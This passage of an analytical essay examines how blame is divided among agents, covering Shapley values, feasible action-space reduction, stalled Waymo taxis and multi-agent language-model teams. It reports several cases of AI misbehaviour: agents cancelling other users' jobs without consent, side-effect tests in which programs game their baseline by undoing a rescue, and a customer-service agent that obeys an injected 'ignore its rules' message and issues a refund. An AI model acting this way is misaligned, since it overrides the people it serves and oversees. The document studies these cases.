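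The list of available actions therefore partly serves as a norm. A modeler who thinks that trucks shouldn't have to brake for merging cars can leave braking off the list, and the result will look like a finding about what trucks can do. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out conventional norms and the law.

### Blame for not being perfect

Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a case that counts against their approach. Two drivers are heading toward an intersection, both below the speed limit. One runs a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash whatever they did. The other would probably have avoided it by speeding. If each driver's conduct is compared with the best available alternative, the driver who obeyed the law deserves more of the blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues respond that judging conduct by rules can complement their approach, though they don't combine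 the two.

A related objection is that the best alternative often depends on things the contributor couldn't have known. Keeping left was Ben's best alternative only because Ana kept left, which he may have had no way to predict. Baier, Funke and Majumdar, in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, address this by distinguishing two kinds of responsibility. A group is causally responsible for an outcome if a different plan would have avoided it, given what everyone else did. It is strategically responsible if, at some point and given what it knew then, it could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome whatever the others did. For both kinds, only the smallest such groups count, and the Shapley value turns the result into shares.

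If Ana and Ben choose at the same moment, each is causally responsible alone, but they are strategically responsible only as a pair. Each bears half the blame on either measure. Suppose instead that Ben sees in time to respond that Ana is keeping left, but keeps right anyway, as he would have done whatever she did. The causal shares are still equal, but Ben bears all the strategic blame because only he could have guaranteed a safe pass (new calculations).

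The strategic version is more plausible here, but it requires certainty, which makes it too lenient when chance plays a part. On the icy road, two cars might crash even if both brake, so no group could have guaranteed safety. Nobody is therefore strategically responsible for the crash, even though neither car braked. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure handles such cases better because it is based on how much the group could have expected to reduce the risk.

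### When doing better raises the blame

If blame is supposed to encourage good conduct, an agent shouldn't receive more of it for improving. The Shapley value violates this requirement, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call performance monotonicity. Under it, an agent's blame must not rise if the agent changes its policy, the others keep theirs, and the return does not fall.

Their proof uses a small game that we can read as a story about a leak. Two engineers are on shift, and the leak will do damage of 2 if they leave it alone. Either can repair it completely or apply a patch, which prevents 0.9 of the damage but makes a full repair impossible. The second engineer does nothing. The table compares the outcome if the first also does nothing with the outcome if the first applies a patch. The last row uses the alternative method explained below.

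| | First does nothing | First applies a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 2 | 1.1 |
| Damage the first alone could have prevented | 2 | 1.1 |
| Damage the second alone could have prevented | 2 | 0 |
| First engineer's Shapley share | 1 | 1.1 |
| Second engineer's Shapley share | 1 | 0 |
| First engineer's blame by average participation | 1 | 0.73 |

The patch nearly halves the damage but raises the first engineer's share from 1 to 1.1. Once the patch is on, the second engineer can't do anything useful, so the first is blamed for all the remaining damage. This is defensible as an account of who could have prevented that damage, but it creates a bad incentive, because an engineer who can't manage a full repair gets less blame by leaving the leak alone.

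Using a fixed reference in which both engineers repair the leak gives the same shares (a new calculation), so re-optimizing isn't the cause. The problem also isn't specific to the Shapley value. When neither engineer acts, any rule that treats equal contributors equally and divides the whole amount must give each of them 1. After the patch, if the rule also gives nothing to someone who makes no difference, it must give the second engineer zero and the first the whole 1.1. So no rule can meet these three requirements and also satisfy performance monotonicity.

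Triantafyllou and colleagues also found the violation in a simulation where two programs steer one vehicle across a grid of 64 squares, some of which carry a penalty for entering. The first program chooses the moves but sometimes treats penalized squares as ordinary ones. The second can override a move for a small penalty, and decides when to do so using a model of how often the first program chooses well.

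When that model is accurate, the second program does the best it can given the first one's behavior, so its blame should be at its lowest. But its Shapley share was lower for some inaccurate models, so the second program could have reduced its blame by modeling the first one inaccurately.

### Average participation

Their alternative, average participation, calculates how much each non-empty group could have improved the return. It divides each group's amount equally among its members, leaving out anyone who makes no difference to any group. An agent's blame is the sum of its shares divided by the number of non-empty groups.

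After the patch, the first engineer alone could have prevented 1.1, the second alone nothing, and the two together 1.1. The first engineer's blame is (1.1 + 0 + 1.1) / 3 = 0.73, down from 1. In the simulation, average participation gave the second program the least blame when its model was accurate. The general guarantee is weaker than performance monotonicity, because it covers only improvements that don't change which agents can make a difference.

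The drawback is that some of the blame goes to nobody. In another test, four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all chose the wrong action. To succeed, the team needed agents with a combined weight of at least 1, 7, 9 or 10, depending on the version, to choose correctly. The table shows how much of the gap each method attributes in total. The percentages are new calculations from this setup.

| Fewest agents who could have fixed the problem | Changing one agent at a time | Average participation | Shapley value |
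|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 100% |

If a failure could be corrected only by all four agents together, average participation leaves 93% of the blame unassigned. A court that used this method to divide the cost of the damage would leave the victim to pay most of it. The method is better suited to someone who runs a team of programs and wants each of them to improve, since the blame is then only a signal and doesn't have to cover a loss.

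Average participation is also more robust when the investigator has to estimate the agents' policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues want such estimates never to increase anyone's blame, a requirement they name after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Cautious versions of each method, which meet this requirement, assign too little blame. In the tests, average participation stayed closest to the result it would have given with full information, while the cautious Shapley value differed more from its own but assigned more blame in total.

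## Agents that are never inactive

The two engineers could leave the leak alone, so it was clear what doing nothing meant, even though it was the wrong choice. Many machines don't have such an option, because stopping is also an action and can cause harm. A car in traffic affects the drivers behind it whether it moves or stops. A trading program that stops can leave its owner holding shares that are losing value, and if a hospital turns off a monitoring service, nurses lose the alarms they rely on.

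### Stopped cars in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its driverless taxis in the city to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing, and that it waits for an answer. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections.

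Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help, but in more than 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with cars. It also reports that at least three stopped cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

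Some ways of stopping are more harmful than others. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company later suspended its service and directed the cars to pull over and park. A parked car and a car waiting in a traffic lane are both stationary, but the waiting car is much more likely to block an ambulance. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he thinks the jams show the need for a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the state an automated car falls back on when it can't continue. He also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, and suspects that such jams are hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent.

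If standing still is the reference behavior, the car that delayed the ambulance did exactly what the reference prescribes.

### Scoring a move by the options it takes away

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* that agents in traffic "cannot choose not to act". They therefore compare an agent's actual move with a prescribed one, the *move de rigueur*, and measure how much the actual move reduces another agent's safe options.

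In their model, agents occupy cells on a grid. In each turn an agent can stay where it is or move one to four cells in any of four directions, which gives it 17 possible moves. A move is feasible if it doesn't lead to a collision, given what the others do. Let n be the number of feasible moves that agent j has when everyone does what they actually did. Let n* be the number it would have had if agent i had made its prescribed move and everyone else's conduct had stayed the same. The score of agent i toward agent j is

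FeAR = (n* − n) / n*.

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and the score lies between −1 and 1. If it is positive, agent i took options away from agent j, which George and colleagues call assertive. A score of 1 means agent j had no safe move left. If the score is negative, agent i gave agent j more options than the norm required, which they call courteous.

In their lane example, agent 1 is to the left of agent 2, and both move one cell to the right. Each leaves the other with five feasible moves. The table shows the agents' scores under three norms.

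| Prescribed move for both | Agent 2's options if agent 1 complies | Agent 1's score | Agent 1's options if agent 2 complies | Agent 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 6 | 0.17 | 4 | −0.25 |
| Move one cell right | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Move two cells right | 4 | −0.25 | 6 | 0.17 |

If the norm is to stay put, agent 1 crowded agent 2, which could otherwise have moved one cell to the left. If the norm is to move two cells, agent 1 held back, because moving two cells would have forced agent 2 to get out of the way. The verdict on agent 2 also reverses, since moving right made room for agent 1 under the stay-put norm but not enough room under the two-cell norm.

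This method changes one agent at a time, like the but-for test, but it measures lost options instead of harm. It can therefore assess near misses, and an agent's score for restricting another doesn't depend on what the restricted agent then does. Its weakness is that it counts every option equally. A driver who can no longer brake has lost more than one who can no longer turn left, but the score is the same if each has lost one option out of six.

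### Prescribed moves that are safe together

An agent that makes its prescribed move always gets a score of zero toward every other agent. If all agents could make their prescribed moves and still collide, nobody would be responsible for the crash. George and colleagues therefore require that the prescribed moves cause no collisions when every agent follows them.

Checking each move separately isn't enough. At an intersection, either of two cars can safely drive on if the other waits, but it isn't safe for both to drive on. Harm games have the same problem, as we saw with the two doctors whose guidelines were each sensible but dangerous together.

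More than one set of moves can pass this test, as with the right of way at the icy junction. Joint safety rules out bad reference profiles, but something else, such as a traffic law, has to decide among the rest.

The test also needs to cover harms other than collisions. If every agent on the grid starts at rest, "stay put" is always collision-free, so it is a convenient norm. It would have been a poor norm in San Francisco, where stationary cars didn't hit each other but did block an ambulance. When we divide blame for a delay, the prescribed moves should together prevent the delay. Where some risk is unavoidable, as on the icy road, the moves should at least keep it low.

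George and colleagues admit that prescribing a move for every situation is difficult, and may be impossible in advance when circumstances are unfamiliar. They suggest automating this with methods such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules under which a vehicle is responsible for a crash if it deviated from its "proper response". Their own measure treats deviations more leniently, since an agent that departs from its prescribed move to make room for others gets a negative score.

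### Continuous motion and groups

Real cars and pedestrians move continuously rather than from cell to cell, so *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) lets agents accelerate by different amounts in any direction. It divides the possible accelerations into small blocks and counts a block as safe only if no acceleration in it leads to a collision within a short period. The total size of the safe blocks replaces the number of feasible moves.

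In most of the examples, the prescribed move is to keep the same speed and direction. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and reduces the pedestrian's safe options by 30%, so the robot's score is 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot about 10% more options, so the pedestrian's score is −0.1.

However, slowing down isn't always courteous. When two agents' paths cross, an agent that slows down scores 0.1 because it stays in the other's way longer. If it speeds up, it clears the path sooner and scores −0.2.

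Keeping the same speed and direction is a simple norm, but it isn't always jointly safe, since two cars on crossing paths may collide if neither brakes. For a more crowded scene, George and colleagues take the prescribed moves from a model in which simulated pedestrians steer away from each other. That model doesn't guarantee safety either, although it produced no collisions in the scene they tested. Four agents in this scene cross each other's paths in a ring and would get stuck if they were all too cautious.

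George and colleagues suggest that a prescribed move could be what the law allows, what people do intuitively, or the fail-safe action that engineers program into a machine. Ideally, these would be the same, but in San Francisco the four-way stop rule required the cars to take their turn and cross, while some of them were programmed to wait for a reply as a fail-safe.

Because the method changes one agent at a time, it fails when a harm is overdetermined. If two agents accelerate toward a third standing between them, the third has no safe option left. But each of the two gets a score of zero toward the third, because the other would have hit it anyway.

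*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by returning a whole group to its prescribed moves at once. In its main example, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian, so each scores zero alone, but together they have a positive score. Individual scores show the robot restricting only three of the pedestrians, whereas group scores show it restricting all seven.

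The group scores can also rank agents by influence, either through the Shapley value or by sorting agents into tiers. The top tier contains agents that restrict someone's options alone or in a small group, and lower tiers contain agents whose influence appears only once those above them are counted. In the robot example, the tiers closely matched the Shapley ranking, with correlations between 0.93 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was as low as 0.22 for rankings based on individual scores. The tiers can take less computing because they don't require scores for every possible group, but they don't show how much more influence one agent has than another. George and colleagues therefore suggest the Shapley value for dividing penalties.

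If we count lost options as the harm, we get an ordinary harm game with a fixed reference profile. The robot and the pedestrian who block the same two moves are then each blamed for one lost option (a new calculation), just as the two campers shared the blame for the lodge.

In 750 simulated cases with eight agents each, group effects were most common when the agents were close together and crossed an intersection aggressively. Every case used staying put as the norm, so the results don't show how group scores would change under another norm.

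### Default actions in machine learning

Researchers who train teams of programs have needed a reference behavior for more than 20 years. If the whole team receives one reward, a program can't easily tell whether its own action helped. A common answer is the difference reward, which *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) gives as

D = R(what everyone did) − R(the same, but with this agent's action replaced by a default).

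*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the second term as the reward the team would have received without that agent. This description matches the formula only if taking the default action has the same effect as being absent, which is not true of a robot that stands still in a narrow corridor.

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns that choosing the default "can be problematic". One way to avoid the choice is to use a self-baseline, the average result under the agent's current policy. The 2017 paper's method, COMA, computes this average from a learned estimate of future reward, so it needs neither a default nor extra simulations. But according to *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), the average is accurate only if the agent has tried each action often enough. That is hard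 when an action can be any speed or steering angle, and the paper returns to a default.

The choice of default matters less for training than for blame. Suppose one action earns the team 10 and another earns 4. If the default earns 7, the agent's scores for the two actions are 3 and −3. If the default earns 2, they are 8 and 2. The first action is ahead by 6 either way, so the agent learns to prefer it. But when we divide blame, the sign of the score decides whether the agent is blamed at all.

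Another line of research tries to stop programs from causing unnecessary damage while they do a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the program's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline. They compare three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the program began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the program takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty for something the person does.
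- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the program had never done anything. In another test, a vase will fall off a belt and break unless the program removes it. The program removes the vase, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt so that the outcome matches the baseline.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the program had done nothing in its latest step only. Krakovna and colleagues also simulate what would happen next, so that delayed damage still counts. This version avoids both problems.

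The second problem also applies to blame. If the reference is total inaction, a machine that rescues someone and then undoes the rescue counts as having done no harm.

In these tests, doing nothing has the same effect as turning the program off for one step. That is harmless in a small grid world, but a car that does nothing on a bend leaves the road. If doing nothing is the baseline, the comparison leaves out any damage that leaving the road would also have caused. Krakovna and colleagues recognize that such a baseline can excuse harm, and suggest that a better one for a car is following the road, which is a simple driving policy rather than inaction.

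### Five references for an AI agent

We can compare the main candidates using a simplified version of the San Francisco case. Suppose a driverless taxi waits in a traffic lane for a remote reply, which a contractor is supposed to provide. The reply is late, and an ambulance behind the taxi loses 40 minutes. If the reply had been prompt, the taxi would have driven on and the ambulance would have lost no time. The contractor's reference is always a prompt reply, but the taxi has five possible references:

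- With a null action, it stands still for 40 minutes whether or not a reply comes.
- With a shutdown, it stands there for 60 minutes until a tow truck arrives.
- The previous version of its software also waits for a reply.
- A human driver would have blocked the lane for 40 minutes one time in ten, for an expected delay of 4 minutes.
- A rule-following policy treats the intersection as a four-way stop and crosses.

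The table shows the Shapley shares in minutes (new calculations).

| Reference for the taxi | Taxi | Contractor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| Shutdown | −40 | 20 | −20 |
| Previous version | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Human driver | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Rule-following policy | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the reference is the null action or the shutdown, the taxi gets credit for blocking an ambulance, because it would at least have driven on if the reply had come. These two seem the worst references for any machine that can do damage by stopping.

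Shutting a machine down is also different from never having used it. Suppose a hospital's monitoring service misses an alarm and a patient is harmed. If the hospital had switched the service off that night, nobody would have been watching, and the patient would have been harmed anyway. If the hospital had never installed it, nurses might have checked on the patient themselves. The service's share of the blame is therefore zero if the reference is being shut down, but positive if the reference is never having been installed.

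Engineers can compare an agent with its previous version to find out whether an update made things worse, but this comparison assigns no blame for faults that the update left in place. Small changes can also add up without any version being blamed for the total. If each of ten updates makes the taxi wait two minutes longer, the latest version is blamed for only two of the extra twenty minutes.

A human in the same role is a natural comparison when a machine takes over human work. The machine can do better than the human overall and still do worse in a particular case. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) cites Waymo's figure that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. A car that blocks an ambulance when most human drivers would have moved still bears blame for the delay. The comparison is less useful for work that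 no human could do, such as answering thousands of requests at once, and it may set too low a standard for a machine that can see or react better than a person.

The rule-following policy seems the best reference for dividing blame, provided the rules are safe when everyone follows them. In San Francisco such a rule already existed, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A careful human's behavior is a reasonable substitute in situations that no rule covers.

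The contractor's share of the blame also depends on its reference. KQED reports that Waymo had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars across the country, and that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company during the power cut. If the contractor's reference is how quickly so few operators can normally reply during a power cut, its share disappears. Someone would then have to ask whether the company should have hired more operators, and add that decision to the game.

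### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

All five references describe what a single agent might have done, but some harms depend on how many agents there are. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a coordinator, one AI agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has their own agent. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Using Anthropic's model Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan, while the team achieved only 30%, even though its agents could message each other.

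When these teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Scores were lower when participation was lower. Yet if the reference behavior is a null action, an agent that never acts gets no share of the blame.

Usual behavior is no better as a reference here. In a Sonnet 5 team of 16, nine in ten agents never act, so an idle agent is behaving typically. If the reference comes from other runs of the same team, there is nothing to attribute on average, as with any self-baseline.

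Agents using GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Like the habitual offender, a GPT agent that does this escapes blame when compared with its own model's usual behavior, but not when compared with Opus 5. Runs with these actions usually scored higher than runs without them, so the agent could get credit if we measure harm as the value lost by the whole group. To blame it for the canceled jobs, we would have to measure the harm to each user separately.

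Another test used a fully booked clinic, where each urgent patient needed an appointment by a deadline and the clinic had to rebook whoever lost their place. The teams did both for 70.5% of patients when using Opus 5 and 65.3% when using Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent stricter instructions, including not to send an urgent patient elsewhere and to book the appointment before ending the call. The table shows, in percentage points, how many of the teams' failures would be attributable under each of three references (new calculations).

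| Reference | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team usually does | 0 | 0 |
| One coordinator for all patients | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| The same team with stricter instructions | 24.8 | 26.5 |

The coordinator replaces all the agents, so it doesn't specify what each should have done and can't be their reference profile. It can be the reference for whoever decided to give each patient a separate agent. If we add that person as a contributor and use the agents' usual behavior as their reference, the person bears all 13.8 points for Opus 5.

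The stricter instructions give each agent a reference behavior. To divide the 24.8 points among the agents, we would also need to know what happens when only some of them follow the instructions, but Paliskara and colleagues gave them to all the agents at once.

Teams of agents often form without anyone deciding to create them. Paliskara and colleagues point out that this can happen when people separately send their agents into the same workspace. No one can then be blamed for choosing a team over a coordinator. Stricter instructions could still serve as the reference behavior, but someone responsible for the shared workspace would have to write them before the agents arrive.

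## Removing, replacing or rewriting language-model agents

Paliskara and colleagues changed all their agents at once, but dividing the blame requires changing them in every possible combination. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu and colleagues did this with teams of language-model agents, programs that use a large language model to decide what to do, write messages and operate software. They repeated this with four different reference behaviors.

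They write the references as a vector b = (b₁, …, bₙ), which is a reference profile under another name. For each group of agents, they put the members in their reference states, leave the other agents as they are, and measure how often the team completes its tasks. They tested four versions of bᵢ:

- With removal, the agent is gone and the others carry on without it.
- With imagined removal, the agent stays, but a language model reads the record of the run and judges whether the team would have succeeded without it.
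- With model replacement, a different language model plays the same role with the same instructions and tools.
- With prompt optimization, the agent keeps its model but gets better written instructions (its prompt) from an automatic optimizer.

Removing an agent uses the absence reference, and replacing its model uses the replacement reference. Optimizing its prompt comes closest to using the best-alternative reference, though the optimizer may not have found the best instructions.

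The scores measure changes in success, but if the harm is the team's failure, an agent's Shapley score is also its share of the blame for that harm. The share is positive if, on average, the team fails less often with the agent in its reference state, and negative if the team fails more often.

The Shapley axioms don't determine which of the four reference behaviors to use, and under them an alternative can affect the shares only through that choice. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) proves that once the values for the actual result are fixed, credit satisfying the axioms can't depend on other ways of reaching the same result.

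### Four kinds of team

Lu and colleagues used four sets of test tasks. PlanCraft has crafting tasks based on the game Minecraft, and WorkBench has office tasks such as scheduling meetings. BrowseComp-Plus has research questions to answer from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems.

Each team had four or five specialized workers, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Workers in independent teams don't communicate, while those in decentralized teams share their findings with each other. Centralized teams add a coordinator, and the workers communicate only with it. Hybrid teams have a coordinator, but the workers also communicate directly with each other. A coordinator and five workers can form 63 different groups, and Lu and colleagues evaluated all of them on 100 tasks, three times each.

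For the decentralized WorkBench team, the choice of reference determines whether the agents receive credit or blame. The team succeeded 20% of the time on a separate set of tasks. With no agents, it would complete none of them, so using removal as the reference gives −20 percentage points of failure to attribute, and the agents together earn credit. With optimized prompts for every agent, the team succeeded 50% of the time, so using those prompts as the reference gives 30 points of blame to divide (new calculations).

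### Removing the coordinator

Lu and colleagues use normalized entropy to measure how concentrated the scores are. It is 1 if all the agents' scores have the same absolute value and close to 0 if one agent has nearly all of the total. The table shows the results for PlanCraft.

| Intervention | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
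| Imagined removal | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 |
| Model replacement | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Prompt optimization | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 |

In centralized and hybrid teams, removal concentrates importance on a few roles and model replacement spreads it out. The other three sets of tasks show the same contrast in these teams, but teams without a coordinator show no consistent pattern. Some of the even spread may be noise, because the median size of a score under model replacement was only 0.012, or about one task in a hundred, and random differences that small can affect any agent.

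Much of the contrast between removing and replacing agents comes from the coordinator. In every centralized and hybrid team, removing the coordinator did more damage than removing any other agent, with scores between −0.16 and −0.34. Giving it a different model usually made little difference, with scores between −0.04 and 0.03.

In a centralized team, the coordinator splits up the task, tells each worker what to do, decides when the team has done enough and writes the final answer. Without it, the team has no subtasks, no messages between workers and no agent to write the answer. Whether the coordinator was excellent or careless, removing it therefore mainly tests whether the system can run at all.

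Suppose a team completes 40 of 100 tasks. With the same workers, it would complete 60 with a competent coordinator and none with no coordinator. The coordinator gets credit for 40 successes if we compare it with having no coordinator, and blame for 20 failures if we compare it with a competent one. If the workers then improve and the team completes 50 tasks, the coordinator's credit in the first comparison rises to 50, although it coordinates no better than before.

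Lu and colleagues make the related point that when researchers give a score of zero to any team that can't run, they confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

On LiveCodeBench, the same problem affects the Coder, the only agent that can write to the program. Removing it gave scores of −0.62 and −0.64 in the two kinds of team without a coordinator, but optimizing its prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03. Across all teams and tasks, only 7 of the 80 removal scores were positive, and none was above 0.017. Under the absence reference, almost no agent is therefore to blame, even in teams that failed most of their tasks.

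### Asking a model to imagine the agent gone

Running every group of agents takes a lot of computation. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, proposed a shortcut for agents that debate a question. After the debate, the agents update their answers while ignoring everything one of them wrote. One weakness is that the other agents' messages may already repeat the ignored agent's arguments.

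Lu and colleagues tested a version in which a separate language model reads the transcripts, with the absent agents marked, and judges whether the task would still have succeeded without them. Judging every group on PlanCraft cost about $27, compared with about $705 for running them.

The judge's answers disagreed with the real runs in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases. In most of these errors, the judge predicted success but the team failed. A more capable judge didn't help, since GPT-5.4 overestimated success more than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Asking the judge to follow a rubric, revise its answer or take a majority vote didn't reliably help either.

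Chance variation between real runs doesn't explain these errors. When Lu and colleagues repeated the real removals, the two rankings of the groups correlated at 0.76 to 0.86. For hybrid teams, the judges' rankings correlated with the real ones at −0.08 to 0.14. Judges did much better with independent teams on LiveCodeBench, probably because a team without the Coder obviously can't write the program.

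Errors in individual cases matter more for assigning blame than for improving a team, because a developer can average over hundreds of tasks while an investigator usually has one accident to explain. A language model's estimate of what would have happened without one agent is weak evidence if the same method is wrong this often about crafting tasks.

### Another model in the same role

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a form of replacement to evaluate the parts of a single agent, such as planning and reasoning, by swapping the default parts for test versions in every combination. Lu and colleagues extended the idea to whole teams, with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as the usual substitute.

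Because a model still fills the coordinator's role, this reference comes closer to measuring how well the coordinator acted. But it compares only two models, so the small scores for coordinators suggest only that GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B coordinated about equally well, and both may have done it badly. If both would have made the same mistake, the coordinator gets no blame for it, just as a careless driver gets none when compared with equally careless drivers.

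The choice of substitute also affects the ranking. In another PlanCraft test, Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes of different sizes and found that the order of the agents changed, especially near the bottom. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. Three Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters performed about equally well in most tests, so larger substitutes weren't always better.

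Replacing an agent with a weak enough substitute has the same effect as removing it, so anyone who reports a share of blame relative to a replacement should name the substitute and report how well it performs the role.

### Better instructions

Removal scores are a poor guide to which agent's prompt needs improving. Lu and colleagues compared ways of picking one agent whose prompt they would optimize. Average success was 49.1% when they picked the agent by its Shapley score for prompt optimization and 44.2% when they picked it by its removal score.

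Prompt optimization raises the question of who counts as the contributor when blame is assigned. Agents in these teams don't write their own prompts or choose their own models, so if a team would have succeeded with better instructions, the developer who wrote the original ones may be to blame. The scores can then show which of the developer's prompts caused the failure.

The optimized prompts also set a demanding standard. The Coder's original prompt was a brief instruction to turn the plan into correct code and fix any failures the Tester reported. The optimized version includes instructions for the Coder to check its method against the examples and never to submit code it suspects is wrong. A careful developer could have written those in advance. But the optimized version also includes advice on particular kinds of problem, such as shortest routes through a network with closed roads, which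 the optimizer drew from earlier failures. It seems unfair to blame a developer for leaving out lessons nobody had learned yet.

### A medical team

The verdict on an agent can also depend on which outcome the investigator measures. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that discuss medical cases. One agent assigns each case to specialists, a lead physician summarizes their discussion, and reviewers check the reasoning and the safety of the answer. Lu and colleagues replaced the agents' models one at a time and tested the team on diagnosis and on medical ethics.

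Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 1 percentage point and the ethics score by 8 points, so the original model helped with both compared with its substitute. Replacing the specialists' model lowered accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 6 points, so the specialists deserve credit for diagnosis and blame for ethics when compared with the substitute.

Replacing the models of three agents (the specialists, the agent that assigns cases and the reasoning reviewer) raised the ethics score by 4 points and preserved diagnostic accuracy. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. An agent can therefore be worse than its replacement but better than no agent. The size of the effect is uncertain because the ethics test has only 200 questions, so 4 points is about eight answers.

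### What an absent agent leaves behind

Removing an agent is difficult if the other agents expect a message from it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to handle this: the absent agent can produce a null output, a frozen reference model can answer in its place, or the system can mask its messages. The simulation repeats the original run until the first turn of an absent agent, then the remaining agents write new messages.

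In an example from Yang, Mallick and colleagues, a Planner proposes the steps of a data analysis, a Database agent retrieves the data, and an Analyst interprets them. A null Database agent might always return an empty table. They warn that the choice of stand-in determines what "absence" means for each role. If the stand-in is too weak, a specialist looks too valuable, and if it is too strong, it can hide a real contribution. They suggest using a smaller model of the same type as the stand-in for a specialist. They haven't tested these proposals.

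Their treatment of failures seems unnecessarily restrictive. When a team scores zero, they drop the Shapley value because there is no credit to divide, and look for the first harmful message instead. But if the stand-ins would have scored 0.3 by themselves, subtracting that score from the team's zero leaves a shortfall of 0.3 to divide.

The same subtraction limits their guarantee that the agents' credit adds up to the team's score in successful runs. If the team scores 0.85 and the stand-ins would have scored 0.3, the credit adds up to only 0.55.

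Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, do not rerun the team, so they need no stand-ins. They take the messages from a single run and work out which groups of agents supplied enough content to support each point in the final answer. In one example, a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agents A and B support it only together, and agent C supports it alone. The Shapley shares are 6.67 for C and 1.67 each for A and B.

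This method deletes the absent agents' contributions and keeps the other agents' words unchanged, so it can't capture how the others would have reacted. Another agent might have noticed that something was missing and supplied it, or might have guessed wrong.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions, using teams of three agents that worked independently and so didn't react to one another's responses. For comparison, they calculated exact Shapley values by having a language model score every combination of the agents' fixed responses. The method's rankings agreed well with the Shapley rankings, with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.58 for removing one agent's response at a time.

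However, the exact values depend on the judge, and combining different responses changes the context in which it evaluates each one. In a sample of 206 scoring criteria, three repeated judgments split two to one on 22% of the criteria for at least one combination. Jiang and colleagues excluded criteria with such splits, so the good agreement applies only to the clearer ones.

They also corrupted agents to see how far the team's score would fall. In one team, the final agent only merged and formatted the others' work, so it had a very small share of the content. Corrupting it still caused a large loss, because it controlled what the user would see. Corrupting an agent shows how much harm it could do, which is useful for deciding where to add safeguards but not for dividing blame for the harm that occurred. Jiang and colleagues warn that people may mistake contribution scores for definitive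 measures of responsibility.

### Replaying a single decision

Sometimes one agent in a team goes wrong at an unknown step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats each step of the agent's run as a contributor and measures the probability of a bad outcome. In the main example, a customer-service agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The mistake is the decision to refund, one step before the payment.

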